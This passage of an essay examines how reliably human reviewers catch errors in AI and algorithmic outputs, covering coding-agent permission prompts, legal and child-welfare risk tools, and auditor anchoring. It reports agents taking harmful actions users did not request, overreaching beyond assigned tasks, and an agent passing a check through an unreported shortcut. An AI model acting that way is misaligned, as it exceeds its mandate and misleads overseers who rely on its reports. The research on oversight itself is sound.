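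The extra work made people readier to accept suggestions but no worse overall at judging them. Whether that harms an organisation depends on whether accepting a bad suggestion is worse than rejecting a good one. For the software company, approving an error probably does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. If the officer can approve with one click but has to write two paragraphs to reject, the process discourages both warranted and unwarranted objections.

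Half of the participants saw three correct suggestions first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but there was no measurable difference in how well the two groups did on the remaining seven. This is better evidence than the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where attention seemed to fade after a single correct task, because that pattern came from a handful of people. But Beck's participants finished all ten tables in about nine minutes on average, and six months of good suggestions might still change how people review.

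A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either. The bonus was small and most participants could expect not to get it, so we can infer little from this about reviewers whose reputations are at stake.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong suggestions and rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall.

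An organisation should be careful about hiring sceptics on this evidence, because four of the seven suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which favoured reviewers who reject more. With that share of errors, a reviewer who becomes ten percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, good or bad, gains 1.4 points of accuracy. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, the same reviewer loses nine points. The sceptics may have been better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, or they may have done well partly because they rejected more of everything, which helps when the AI is unusually bad.

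### One command at a time

Software developers now approve far more AI proposals than doctors do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software), traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

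A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review if nearly all requests are safe, and Anthropic accepts that most probably are. The rate also covers only the requests that users see, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew it as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

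Developers at work may well do better than these testers, who were in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code to lose. But low stakes can't fully explain the poor result, because paid testers in another study also had nothing to lose and did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had set the assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required, taking only about eight seconds per action.

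One debatable case lowered the participants' catch rate. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Participants blocked about two thirds of the other overreaching actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Yan's participants also had more information than users of commercial coding tools usually get. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. On commercial coding tools, most prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and users get richer information mainly when they approve plans or changes to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review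 contributed to 105 of these incidents, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. One example is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Poor information only partly excuses Anthropic's testers. The planted command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it, but many of them probably didn't read it. They also faced only one such command among many ordinary ones, whereas seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were out of bounds.

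The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor assigned the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt might have included more people who click quickly and were less careful from the start.

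Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The article announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts, and reports that this check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. A company can choose a test that favors its product. Still, even if developers working on their own projects caught three times the share of clearly dangerous commands that the testers did, they would approve about 59% of them.

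Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for. This confirms that some harmful actions get past users, but the figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

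The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So people who approve nearly every command are still willing to disagree with the AI when they have an opinion about what it proposes. The difference in rates doesn't measure how much more carefully they review plans, because a rejected plan need not contain an error. The user may just prefer another approach, or may have remembered a requirement while reading. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

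Developers' accounts suggest that they check some agent requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain greater privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort if the danger is visible in the request, but it isn't visible when a routine-looking command runs a harmful script.

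### Does approving wear people down?

A third of those respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An agent's overseer has to follow a fast stream of actions while mostly clicking "approve". Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgments, and over months the overseer may also lose the skills needed to do the work,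 and so the ability to recognise bad work.

Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts and the user has to keep track of a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since reading them takes attention that users are already running short of, and an explanation can itself anchor the reader's judgment.

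This is a position paper, and some steps in its argument have stronger evidence than others. The survey and the permission experiment fit the claim that attention declines, with the caveats above. To support the claim of lasting damage to people's abilities, the paper relies partly on early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which don't show that anyone caught fewer errors. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "potential".

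Yan's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts would solve the problem. In a second group, an AI approved eight of the harmless actions, so participants saw only ten requests, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46% of the overreaching requests, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 requests. Each session involved about two minutes of decisions, so participants may not have had time to get tired. But if so, tiredness does not explain why the first group approved 40% of the overreaching requests.

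Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, agree that reliable agents can make people complacent, but their view is not independent of the paper with Mitchell, which Passi co-wrote. The report adds fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and its best example does not involve tired reviewers.

The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

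Even a rested, fully attentive reviewer who saw only the result would have approved it. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer, so checking only the output fails the test of swapping the evidence. But reading everything the agent did is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

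One of the laboratory's researchers had a quicker check for a different task, in which an agent classified a fly's leg movements. The researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but it works only for someone who knows how flies walk. It can also miss small errors, such as labels one video frame out of place.

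### Evidence attached to each point

The most encouraging experiment, on default judgments, gave reviewers the relevant passages together with the AI's conclusions. A court can grant a default judgment when someone sued over a debt does not respond. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy up debts and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether. In one random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, and the court had rejected none of those six.

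That gate involved no AI drafts. Review can be bad when a person has only four minutes, so poor review of AI drafts may not be due to the AI.

The researchers then built an AI assistant that reads the case file and reports whether the filing meets each requirement. Each answer comes with quotes or tables from the file, which the reviewer can view on the original page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and at most ten minutes per case.

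Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often, on average, than students without it, and took 25.9% less time. They gained most where the facts were scattered over many pages. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment.

Reviewers can become more accurate without catching more errors, by raising fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 unmet requirements (75%), and that students with it caught 75 of the 89 (84%). But six of the eight extra catches concern a single requirement, whether the request matches the original complaint, and Worledge and colleagues warn that differences like this rest on only one or two court cases. There is better evidence that the assistant reduced false alarms. For minor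 defects, students with the assistant correctly accepted 82% of sound filings, compared with 69% for those without it.

These figures also concern defects in the debt buyers' filings. The assistant itself made mistakes, and the students caught most of them. They accepted some errors that unaided students avoided, but this over-reliance lowered accuracy by less than the assistant's correct answers raised it. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests that they were not simply copying it.

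The experiment had no group that received the AI's answers without quotes, so it can't show how much the quotes contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These results support showing people where the evidence is, at least to save time.

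The working conditions may have mattered as much as the assistant. Unaided students caught 73% of the defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, a class of defect the court had missed six times out of six. The students had recent training, more than twice as much time as court staff, and an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure does not include. Court staff have more experience, so they might use the assistant better than students do, but under real time pressure they might also check it less.

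The experiment provides little evidence about omissions. For example, the students had to decide whether the filings contained a sworn declaration, but every case they reviewed had one. Six of the unmet requirements concerned the chain of ownership of the debt, which requires evidence for every sale from one company to the next. Both groups caught three of the six. Citations may be less useful for catching omissions because an AI can't quote a document that is missing from the file, but six cases are far too few to tell.

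### Catch rates side by side

| Study | Task | Reviewer | Kind of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approving a coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues | Editing AI replies to patients | 20 physicians | False statements and overlooked emergencies | 25–35% for each error |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures from company reports | 2,784 online workers | Figure breaks a rule | 31% |
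| Yan | Approving an assistant's everyday actions | 34 people from outside the software industry | Action goes beyond the task | 60% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Checking debt filings without AI | Law students | Unmet legal requirement | 75% |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures from company reports | 2,784 online workers | Figure from the wrong cell | 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures from company reports | 2,784 online workers | Garbled number | 82% |
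| Worledge and colleagues | Checking debt filings with cited AI answers | Law students | Unmet legal requirement | 84% |
| O´Kane and colleagues | Correcting speech-recognition notes | Human reviewers | Clinically significant error | About 88% removed |

The tasks differ too much for the exact order to mean much. But most of the high rates come from tasks in which the reviewer could compare the draft with something specific, such as a number in a table, a quoted passage or a remembered conversation. Rates were low when nothing on the screen pointed to the problem and the reviewer had to recognise it by applying a rule or knowing which symptoms are dangerous. The exception is the command that was visibly dangerous but arrived among routine requests, which most testers let through.

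The rarity of errors may explain part of that, since errors were common in several of the studies with high catch rates. It can't explain all of it, because the law students caught most of the unmet requirements even though only about 6% of the requirements they judged were unmet. They had to answer a separate question about each requirement, so they could not approve a case without at least considering every one.

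The compliance officer's gate is more like the rows with low catch rates. The officer approves a whole page at once, the decisive fact may be missing from it, and recognising that fact as a problem takes some knowledge of the AI Act. The task would be closer to the law students' if the officer answered a separate question about each condition of the exemption, with the relevant passages attached. But if the AI had overlooked the scoring feature, it would attach only passages about converting CVs.

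## Do officials overrule risk ratings that a machine proposes?

Public agencies were asking staff to confirm computed risk ratings long before AI could write a summary, and their records cover decisions with real consequences. How often staff overrule the ratings varies widely. Spanish police reportedly leave about 95% of the ratings in partner-violence cases unchanged, while child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania turned down a third of the cases their software flagged for mandatory investigation.

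### VioGén, where police can only raise the level

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form about the couple and the violence. The interior ministry's VioGén software, launched in 2007, adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how the police protect her. The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

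In 95% of cases, Spanish police keep the risk level that VioGén assigns automatically, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure in 2024, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. Unless the officials had made a new count, all three sources rely on the same 2014 study.

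Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone, which is a different claim from officers leaving it alone in 95% of cases. The claim about cases could be true if a few officers often raise levels and most never do, or if every officer raises them once in twenty cases.

The system has changed considerably since 2014. A 2019 version of the form added a second scale, which measures the risk of homicide. When that scale shows a high risk, the software automatically raises a woman's rating from either of the bottom two levels to "medium" or "high", so it now makes some of the increases that once depended on an officer.

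VioGén-2 replaced the old system on 30 June 2025, under Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). The new system abolishes the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), partly because some women with that rating went on to suffer serious assaults. As before, officers can raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not capture and consider the change necessary to better protect the woman. The 95% figure may not hold for this system.

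The one-way rule also affects what the old figure means, because an officer who thinks a "high" rating is exaggerated has to leave it, and the record then looks the same as agreement.

Raising a risk level creates work for the police, who must apply each level's protection measures at once and reassess a high-risk case within seven days, compared with 30 for a medium-risk one. An officer with too many cases therefore has a reason to leave a doubtful "medium" unchanged. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload.

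Officers have also wrongly lowered the software's ratings. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and officers changed the rating to "no apreciado" (no risk detected) without making further inquiries. In 2020 Spain's National High Court found the interior ministry liable for the poor protection she had received. A higher override rate would not have been an improvement if the additional overrides were like this one.

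Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust its result, and that it greatly reduces bias in professionals' subjective judgments. His defence of the officers' trust is reasonable, since statistical models often predict better than experts do. An officer who overrides a good model on a hunch will usually make the rating less accurate.

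### The officer also supplies the answers

Counting overrides misses the judgment officers exercise when they fill in the form. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports interviews with two policewomen who said that nearly every item requires the officer to make an assessment. The officer must decide, for example, how serious the violence was and whether the man's jealousy is excessive. VioGén's rating is therefore partly the police officer's work, unlike the AI's draft in the compliance officer's case.

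Under the 2025 rules, police can complete the form as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, before the case file goes to court. Only the last version counts. An officer surprised by a "low" risk level may question a neighbour and change an answer, as a careful reviewer should. The software then produces a new level and the officer accepts it, so no override takes place.

Poor answers on the VioGén form can also do more damage than deference to the software. Martínez Garay obtained records of 117 cases that forensic doctors had reassessed using the same form between March 2021 and March 2022. The doctors reached the same risk level as the police in 45.3% of cases, a higher one in 34.2% and a lower one in 20.5%. The level changed in more than half of the cases even though the algorithm was the same.

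The doctors had better information than the police. They could interview the accused man, who usually does not make a statement to the police, and they were better placed to recognise mental disorders. The woman was often calmer by the time they saw her and could remember things she had left out at the police station. An officer could have been right to accept VioGén's calculation and still have recorded the wrong risk level, because an important answer was missing.

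These 117 cases are not typical, so they don't show that police ratings are wrong half the time. Judges in the Valencia region told Martínez Garay's team that they rarely request a forensic assessment, and do so mainly when the pattern of violence is unclear or habitual, or when the VioGén level is high or extreme. But the cases do show how much collecting new evidence can change a rating that looked settled.

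From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get, according to GISWatch. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, notes that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Here too, clerks who disliked the likely profile could in principle have picked another answer, and a count of changed profiles would not have included these cases.

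The system put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people who thought their profile was wrong could not appeal, and that the system shut many out of employment programmes. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres, interviewed staff and unemployed people, and then called for a right of appeal. Without appeals, a clerk who approved a wrong profile was unlikely to hear about the mistake.

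### When a rating is one piece of evidence

Officials may also accept a rating and then decline to act on it. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent crime or break the conditions of temporary leave. Staff start with a 10-item version, move to a 43-item version if the risk looks high, and reassess prisoners every six months.

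Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* notes that the rating influences parole decisions, but it does not determine them. Prison treatment boards classify prisoners, and courts review the boards' decisions. A board can leave a prisoner's rating at "high" and still relax their conditions, so the number of changed ratings would understate how often staff disagree with the tool.

That freedom matters because RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying people who will not reoffend violently and much worse at identifying those who will. Many of its high ratings are false alarms. Martínez Garay thinks low ratings should make it easier for prisoners to get more freedom, but that high ratings should not automatically lead to harsher conditions. Public prosecutors, however, tend to give high and medium ratings great weight without considering the tool's limited accuracy. Since Martínez Garay's analysis, the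 Catalan government has published an outside audit of RisCanvi, which already had a separate scale for reoffending in general.

Spanish judges differ in how they use VioGén's risk ratings. Martínez Garay's team found 104 appeal decisions that discuss the ratings in connection with protective measures. In one case, a Madrid court ordered no protection despite an "extreme" rating, because the man and the woman contradicted each other and nothing else pointed to danger. The provincial court in Cádiz was willing to order a man to stay away based on the police rating alone, even if it was low. Judges in Málaga twice dismissed the tool as scientifically unsupported. The sample is too small and uneven to show what Spanish judges usually do.

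### Allegheny County, where the software showed wrong scores

The best evidence comes from a fault in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff in August 2016. The tool scores each call from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the score for removal risk is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

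For a time the software calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query wrongly returned a zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The county had in effect seeded errors in real cases, by accident and without warning anyone.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those wrongly given that label. Since the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, the rate for correctly labelled ones must have been higher. Workers thus treated cases with the same label differently depending on the evidence, which is one of the two things that independent judgment requires.

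They were better at noticing scores that were too low. The pattern is clearest among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Workers sent the case for investigation | Investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Other cases | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that call workers made better decisions by departing from the score in these cases. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services to the family. Families whose displayed score was too low were much more likely to receive services than other families with similar displayed scores.

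There is less evidence that workers were right to screen out cases. Nobody investigated those cases, so the study has no comparable outcome for them. Except among the very highest scores, workers also treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. "Received services" does not directly measure harm to a child, because it records another official's decision.

The study also looked at cases that deserved the mandatory label, whatever the screen showed. Workers investigated these at about the same rate even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This appears to satisfy the other half of the definition, that the verdict should stay the same when only the draft changes.

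But the tool clearly influenced the workers. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. That increase is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. The underestimated cases may have involved more alarming phone calls, or the tool may have changed what workers looked for in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not settle the question because they could not randomly assign wrong scores to calls about children in possible danger.

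The workers had several advantages over an officer with only a one-page summary. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves. They were also not supposed to follow the score every time, because it covered only one of the things they had to consider. Some had presumably screened calls before the county introduced the tool. They may not have known that any score was wrong, but they didn't need to, because they had other evidence.

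Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the label, yet they still dropped a third of the labelled cases. So making overrides inconvenient does not always lead people to accept nearly every label. The agency continued to investigate about 45% of calls, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. A worker who wanted to follow every label would have had to drop other cases.

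### Judges who depart from the score

The results have been less encouraging when other officials departed from a machine's ratings. Many US courts give judges a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. In their review of the research, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study that found no effect and another that found a smaller effect than supporters had hoped for, in large part because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the recommendations.

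One study in the review found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew after courts introduced the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Some of those judges may have known something about the defendant that the score did not reflect, but that alone probably does not explain why the overrides were so uneven. Allegheny's call workers did not show this pattern.

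A study of sentencing in Maryland comes closer to testing whether officials catch errors, though people, rather than a machine, had miscalculated the recommended sentences. The judges were not rubber-stamping, since they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. But for violent offences, they were more likely to go along with those that were mistakenly too low.

### What a low override rate can prove

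Like any approval rate, a low override rate is hard to interpret without the error rate. If 20% of VioGén's ratings were too low, officers who raised only 5% of all ratings would miss at least three quarters of those errors.

The obvious way to find VioGén's error rate is to see what happens to the women afterwards. Martínez Garay summarises a study by López-Ossorio and colleagues (2019) that followed 7,147 complaints for ten months, during which 14.3% of the women reported new violence. The figure was 9% among women rated "low" or "no apreciado" and 17% among those with higher ratings.

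These figures imply that about two thirds of the women had a rating of "medium" or above, whereas Eticas gives only 13% for active cases in 2021. Risk levels may fall as a case goes on, but the study may also have separated low from high ratings at a different point than the one described. I would therefore not use these figures to calculate the officers' catch rate.

Better figures of this kind would still not measure the officers' errors directly. When a woman with a high rating suffers no further violence, the police may have prevented it. When a woman with a low rating is attacked, the rating may still have been reasonable, because some women at low risk will be attacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks whose answer people could in principle know from predictions about what someone will do, which even the best reviewer will often get wrong. The Spanish police are making such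 predictions, whereas the compliance officer could in principle find out whether the tool scores applicants.

VioGén's risk ratings appear to have carried some information, even though many women rated at low risk were later killed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at those levels, so ratings assigned at random in the same proportions would have put about 85 of the 98 women there. The comparison is rough because the homicides come from different years.

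It does not excuse the officers either. The only correction they could make was to raise a rating that was too low. Judging how well they used that power would require checking how many of the 55 files contained a warning that the form had missed.

Of these cases, only the Allegheny data include a correct rating for each decision, and it is correct only in the sense that the model would have produced it from the right inputs. The forensic reassessments in Spain are the next best evidence, but they cover a small and unusual group of women. For most of VioGén's ratings, the 95% agreement rate doesn't show whether officers checked carefully and seldom found reason to object, or seldom checked at all.

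The time reviewers spend on each case can sometimes show whether they exercise independent judgment when the override rate cannot. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to pick out claims in which the diagnosis did not match its list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

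Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software used simple code matching, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of their case to go ahead.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have noticed if a record contradicted the software, though the software may have sorted most of the claims correctly.

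## How do auditors judge when they have seen the client's answer first?

Auditors, like the compliance officer, start from someone else's conclusion. Accounting researchers have studied this since about 1980, often by giving auditors the same case with different answers attached.

Auditors should be better than most people at resisting the influence of a draft. Their standards require professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. They also know that the client gains from a favourable verdict, whereas an AI that drafts a risk classification has no financial stake in it. If auditors still tend to favour the client's answer, a compliance officer without their training could easily do the same with an AI's draft.

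### Rating a flaw that management has already rated

The audit task most like the compliance officer's comes from the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Section 404, a company's management reports on its internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The auditor then reports on the same controls. According to *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the original rulebook for this work from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, Congress emphasized both reports because reliable accounts depend on effective controls.

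A flaw in these controls is a control deficiency. If it is important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting, it is a "significant deficiency". If it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get into the accounts unnoticed, it is a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on the controls. The grade therefore has consequences, much as the "high-risk" label does under the AI Act. Estep (2016), in *Auditor Integration of IT Specialist Input on Internal Control Issues*, describes the official guidance on grading as subjective and often difficult to apply to actual deficiencies.

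Management usually rates a flaw first, because companies test their controls before the audit to leave time for repairs. Brown's *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2013) points out that management also has a reason to be lenient, since an adverse opinion can raise a company's cost of capital and audit fees. Brown cites a study by Bedard and Graham of 3,990 deficiencies recorded in auditors' workpapers. Management had initially given a milder rating to 71.4% of the flaws that ended up as material weaknesses.

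Those auditors did not approve everything. But the figure leaves out flaws that management rated as less serious than they were and the auditors did not reclassify, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the underrated flaws the auditors caught.

In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) had senior auditors assess the severity of control problems. Knowing management's classification influenced the auditors' initial assessments. The researchers call management the "first mover" and the auditor the "second mover".

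Earley and colleagues concluded that auditors were influenced by management's rating without intending to be. They designed the experiment to distinguish this effect from deliberate reliance, since an auditor might follow the rating on purpose because managers know their own business. They attribute the unintended influence to the curse of knowledge, so an auditor could sincerely try to set the rating aside and still be influenced by it.

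Earley and colleagues reduced management's influence on auditors by asking them to evaluate and write down how likely the flaw was to affect the accounts and how large the effect could be.

Suppose a clerk can issue credit notes without anyone's approval. The company discovers the gap, examines forty past notes, finds them all genuine and rates the flaw a minor deficiency. An auditor who starts from that rating may find the forty notes reassuring, but one who has to write down how likely an error is and how large it could be must work out what could have gone wrong. If the clerk issues $2 million of credit notes a month and a false one would go unnoticed for three months, up to $6 million could be wrong. If the auditor treats errors above $5 million as material, the flaw may well be a material weakness.

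The forty genuine notes do not determine how severe the flaw is, because under US standards severity does not depend on whether a flaw has already caused an error. Auditors seem to find this rule hard to apply. Brown cites an experiment by Asare, Majoor and Wright in which auditors rated flaws as more severe when the flaws had already led to small errors in the accounts.

But writing down the parts of a judgment does not always help. In another experiment, people who had to document the components of a fraud assessment rated significant control weaknesses more favourably, and judged them less well, than people who used other formats.

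### Explanations and frames of mind

Management's rating usually comes with an explanation, and auditors respond to parts of it that should not matter. In an experiment by Wolfe and Mauldin that Brown describes, audit seniors considered a control failure about twice as severe when management had broken a promise to carry out the control as when it had misunderstood how the control worked. The difference disappeared if management offered to perform the control again, even though the financial year was over and the offer could not repair the control for the period under audit.

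Brown also cites Kaplan and colleagues, who found that favourable assessments from management swayed less experienced auditors more than experienced ones.

In Brown's own experiment, 83 auditors with an average of three and a half years of experience assessed a control flaw that management had rated leniently. Beforehand, they joined a simulated planning meeting about schedules and other administrative matters. The proposals were worded so that some auditors would naturally argue for them and others against them. Auditors who had argued against the proposals later rated the control flaw as more severe, and management's explanation as less adequate, than those who had argued for them.

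The flaw itself had not changed, so these verdicts depended partly on a conversation about logistics. However, the earlier meeting made little difference when the flaw might have been a material weakness rather than something milder, which Brown attributes to the auditors' natural caution about serious problems. A compliance officer may likewise be alert to an obviously dangerous tool but easier to sway on a borderline one.

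### When the recorded number shapes the test

Researchers looked for anchoring in auditors soon after Tversky and Kahneman described it. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, applied the idea to the probability judgments auditors make from imperfect information. A year later, Kinney and Uecker gave audit seniors two routine tasks and found results consistent with anchoring in both.

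One task was analytical review, in which the auditor uses other information to predict what a figure should be and compares the prediction with the figure in the client's books. A large gap calls for investigation. Kinney and Uecker thought it could be important to form the prediction before considering the recorded figure. Auditors can typically see the client's unaudited figures while they do this work.

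Seeing the client's figure first could lead an auditor to overlook a gap that should be investigated. Suppose the client records revenue of $12 million. From the shipping records alone, the auditor would predict $10.5 million, and the audit team investigates any gap above $1 million. The gap is $1.5 million, so the auditor should investigate. But if seeing the recorded figure pulls the prediction halfway towards it, the auditor predicts $11.25 million, finds a gap of $0.75 million and does not investigate.

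With w for the weight the auditor gives to the recorded figure and T for the official threshold, the gap shrinks to (1 − w) of its proper size. The effective threshold becomes:

T / (1 − w)

If an auditor's estimate gives half its weight to the client's figure, a test meant to catch errors above $1 million catches only those above $2 million, even though the auditor has performed the test and can document it honestly. Reading an AI's risk score before estimating the risk creates the same problem.

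Kinney and Uecker's other task was compliance testing, in which auditors examine a sample of transactions to estimate how often a control fails. They also presented a judgment procedure that reduces anchoring in this task. The US accountancy profession used the results in developing its audit sampling standard.

In a follow-up to Kinney and Uecker, experienced auditors did anchor when they evaluated samples, but apparently not on a value stated in the problem. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked private-sector and government auditors to estimate an overall error rate. Information from the previous year appeared to weaken the anchoring because it made the auditors less confident that the sample's error rate represented an acceptable overall rate. A second source of evidence may therefore help when it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the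 first.

Auditors can also anchor on their own expectations. Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information*, found that auditors started with a negative expectation and relied too heavily on negative information. Students in the experiment did not start with this expectation and showed no anchoring. A pessimistic auditor is less likely to approve a client's wrong figure, but a judgment based on habitual pessimism does not follow the evidence either.

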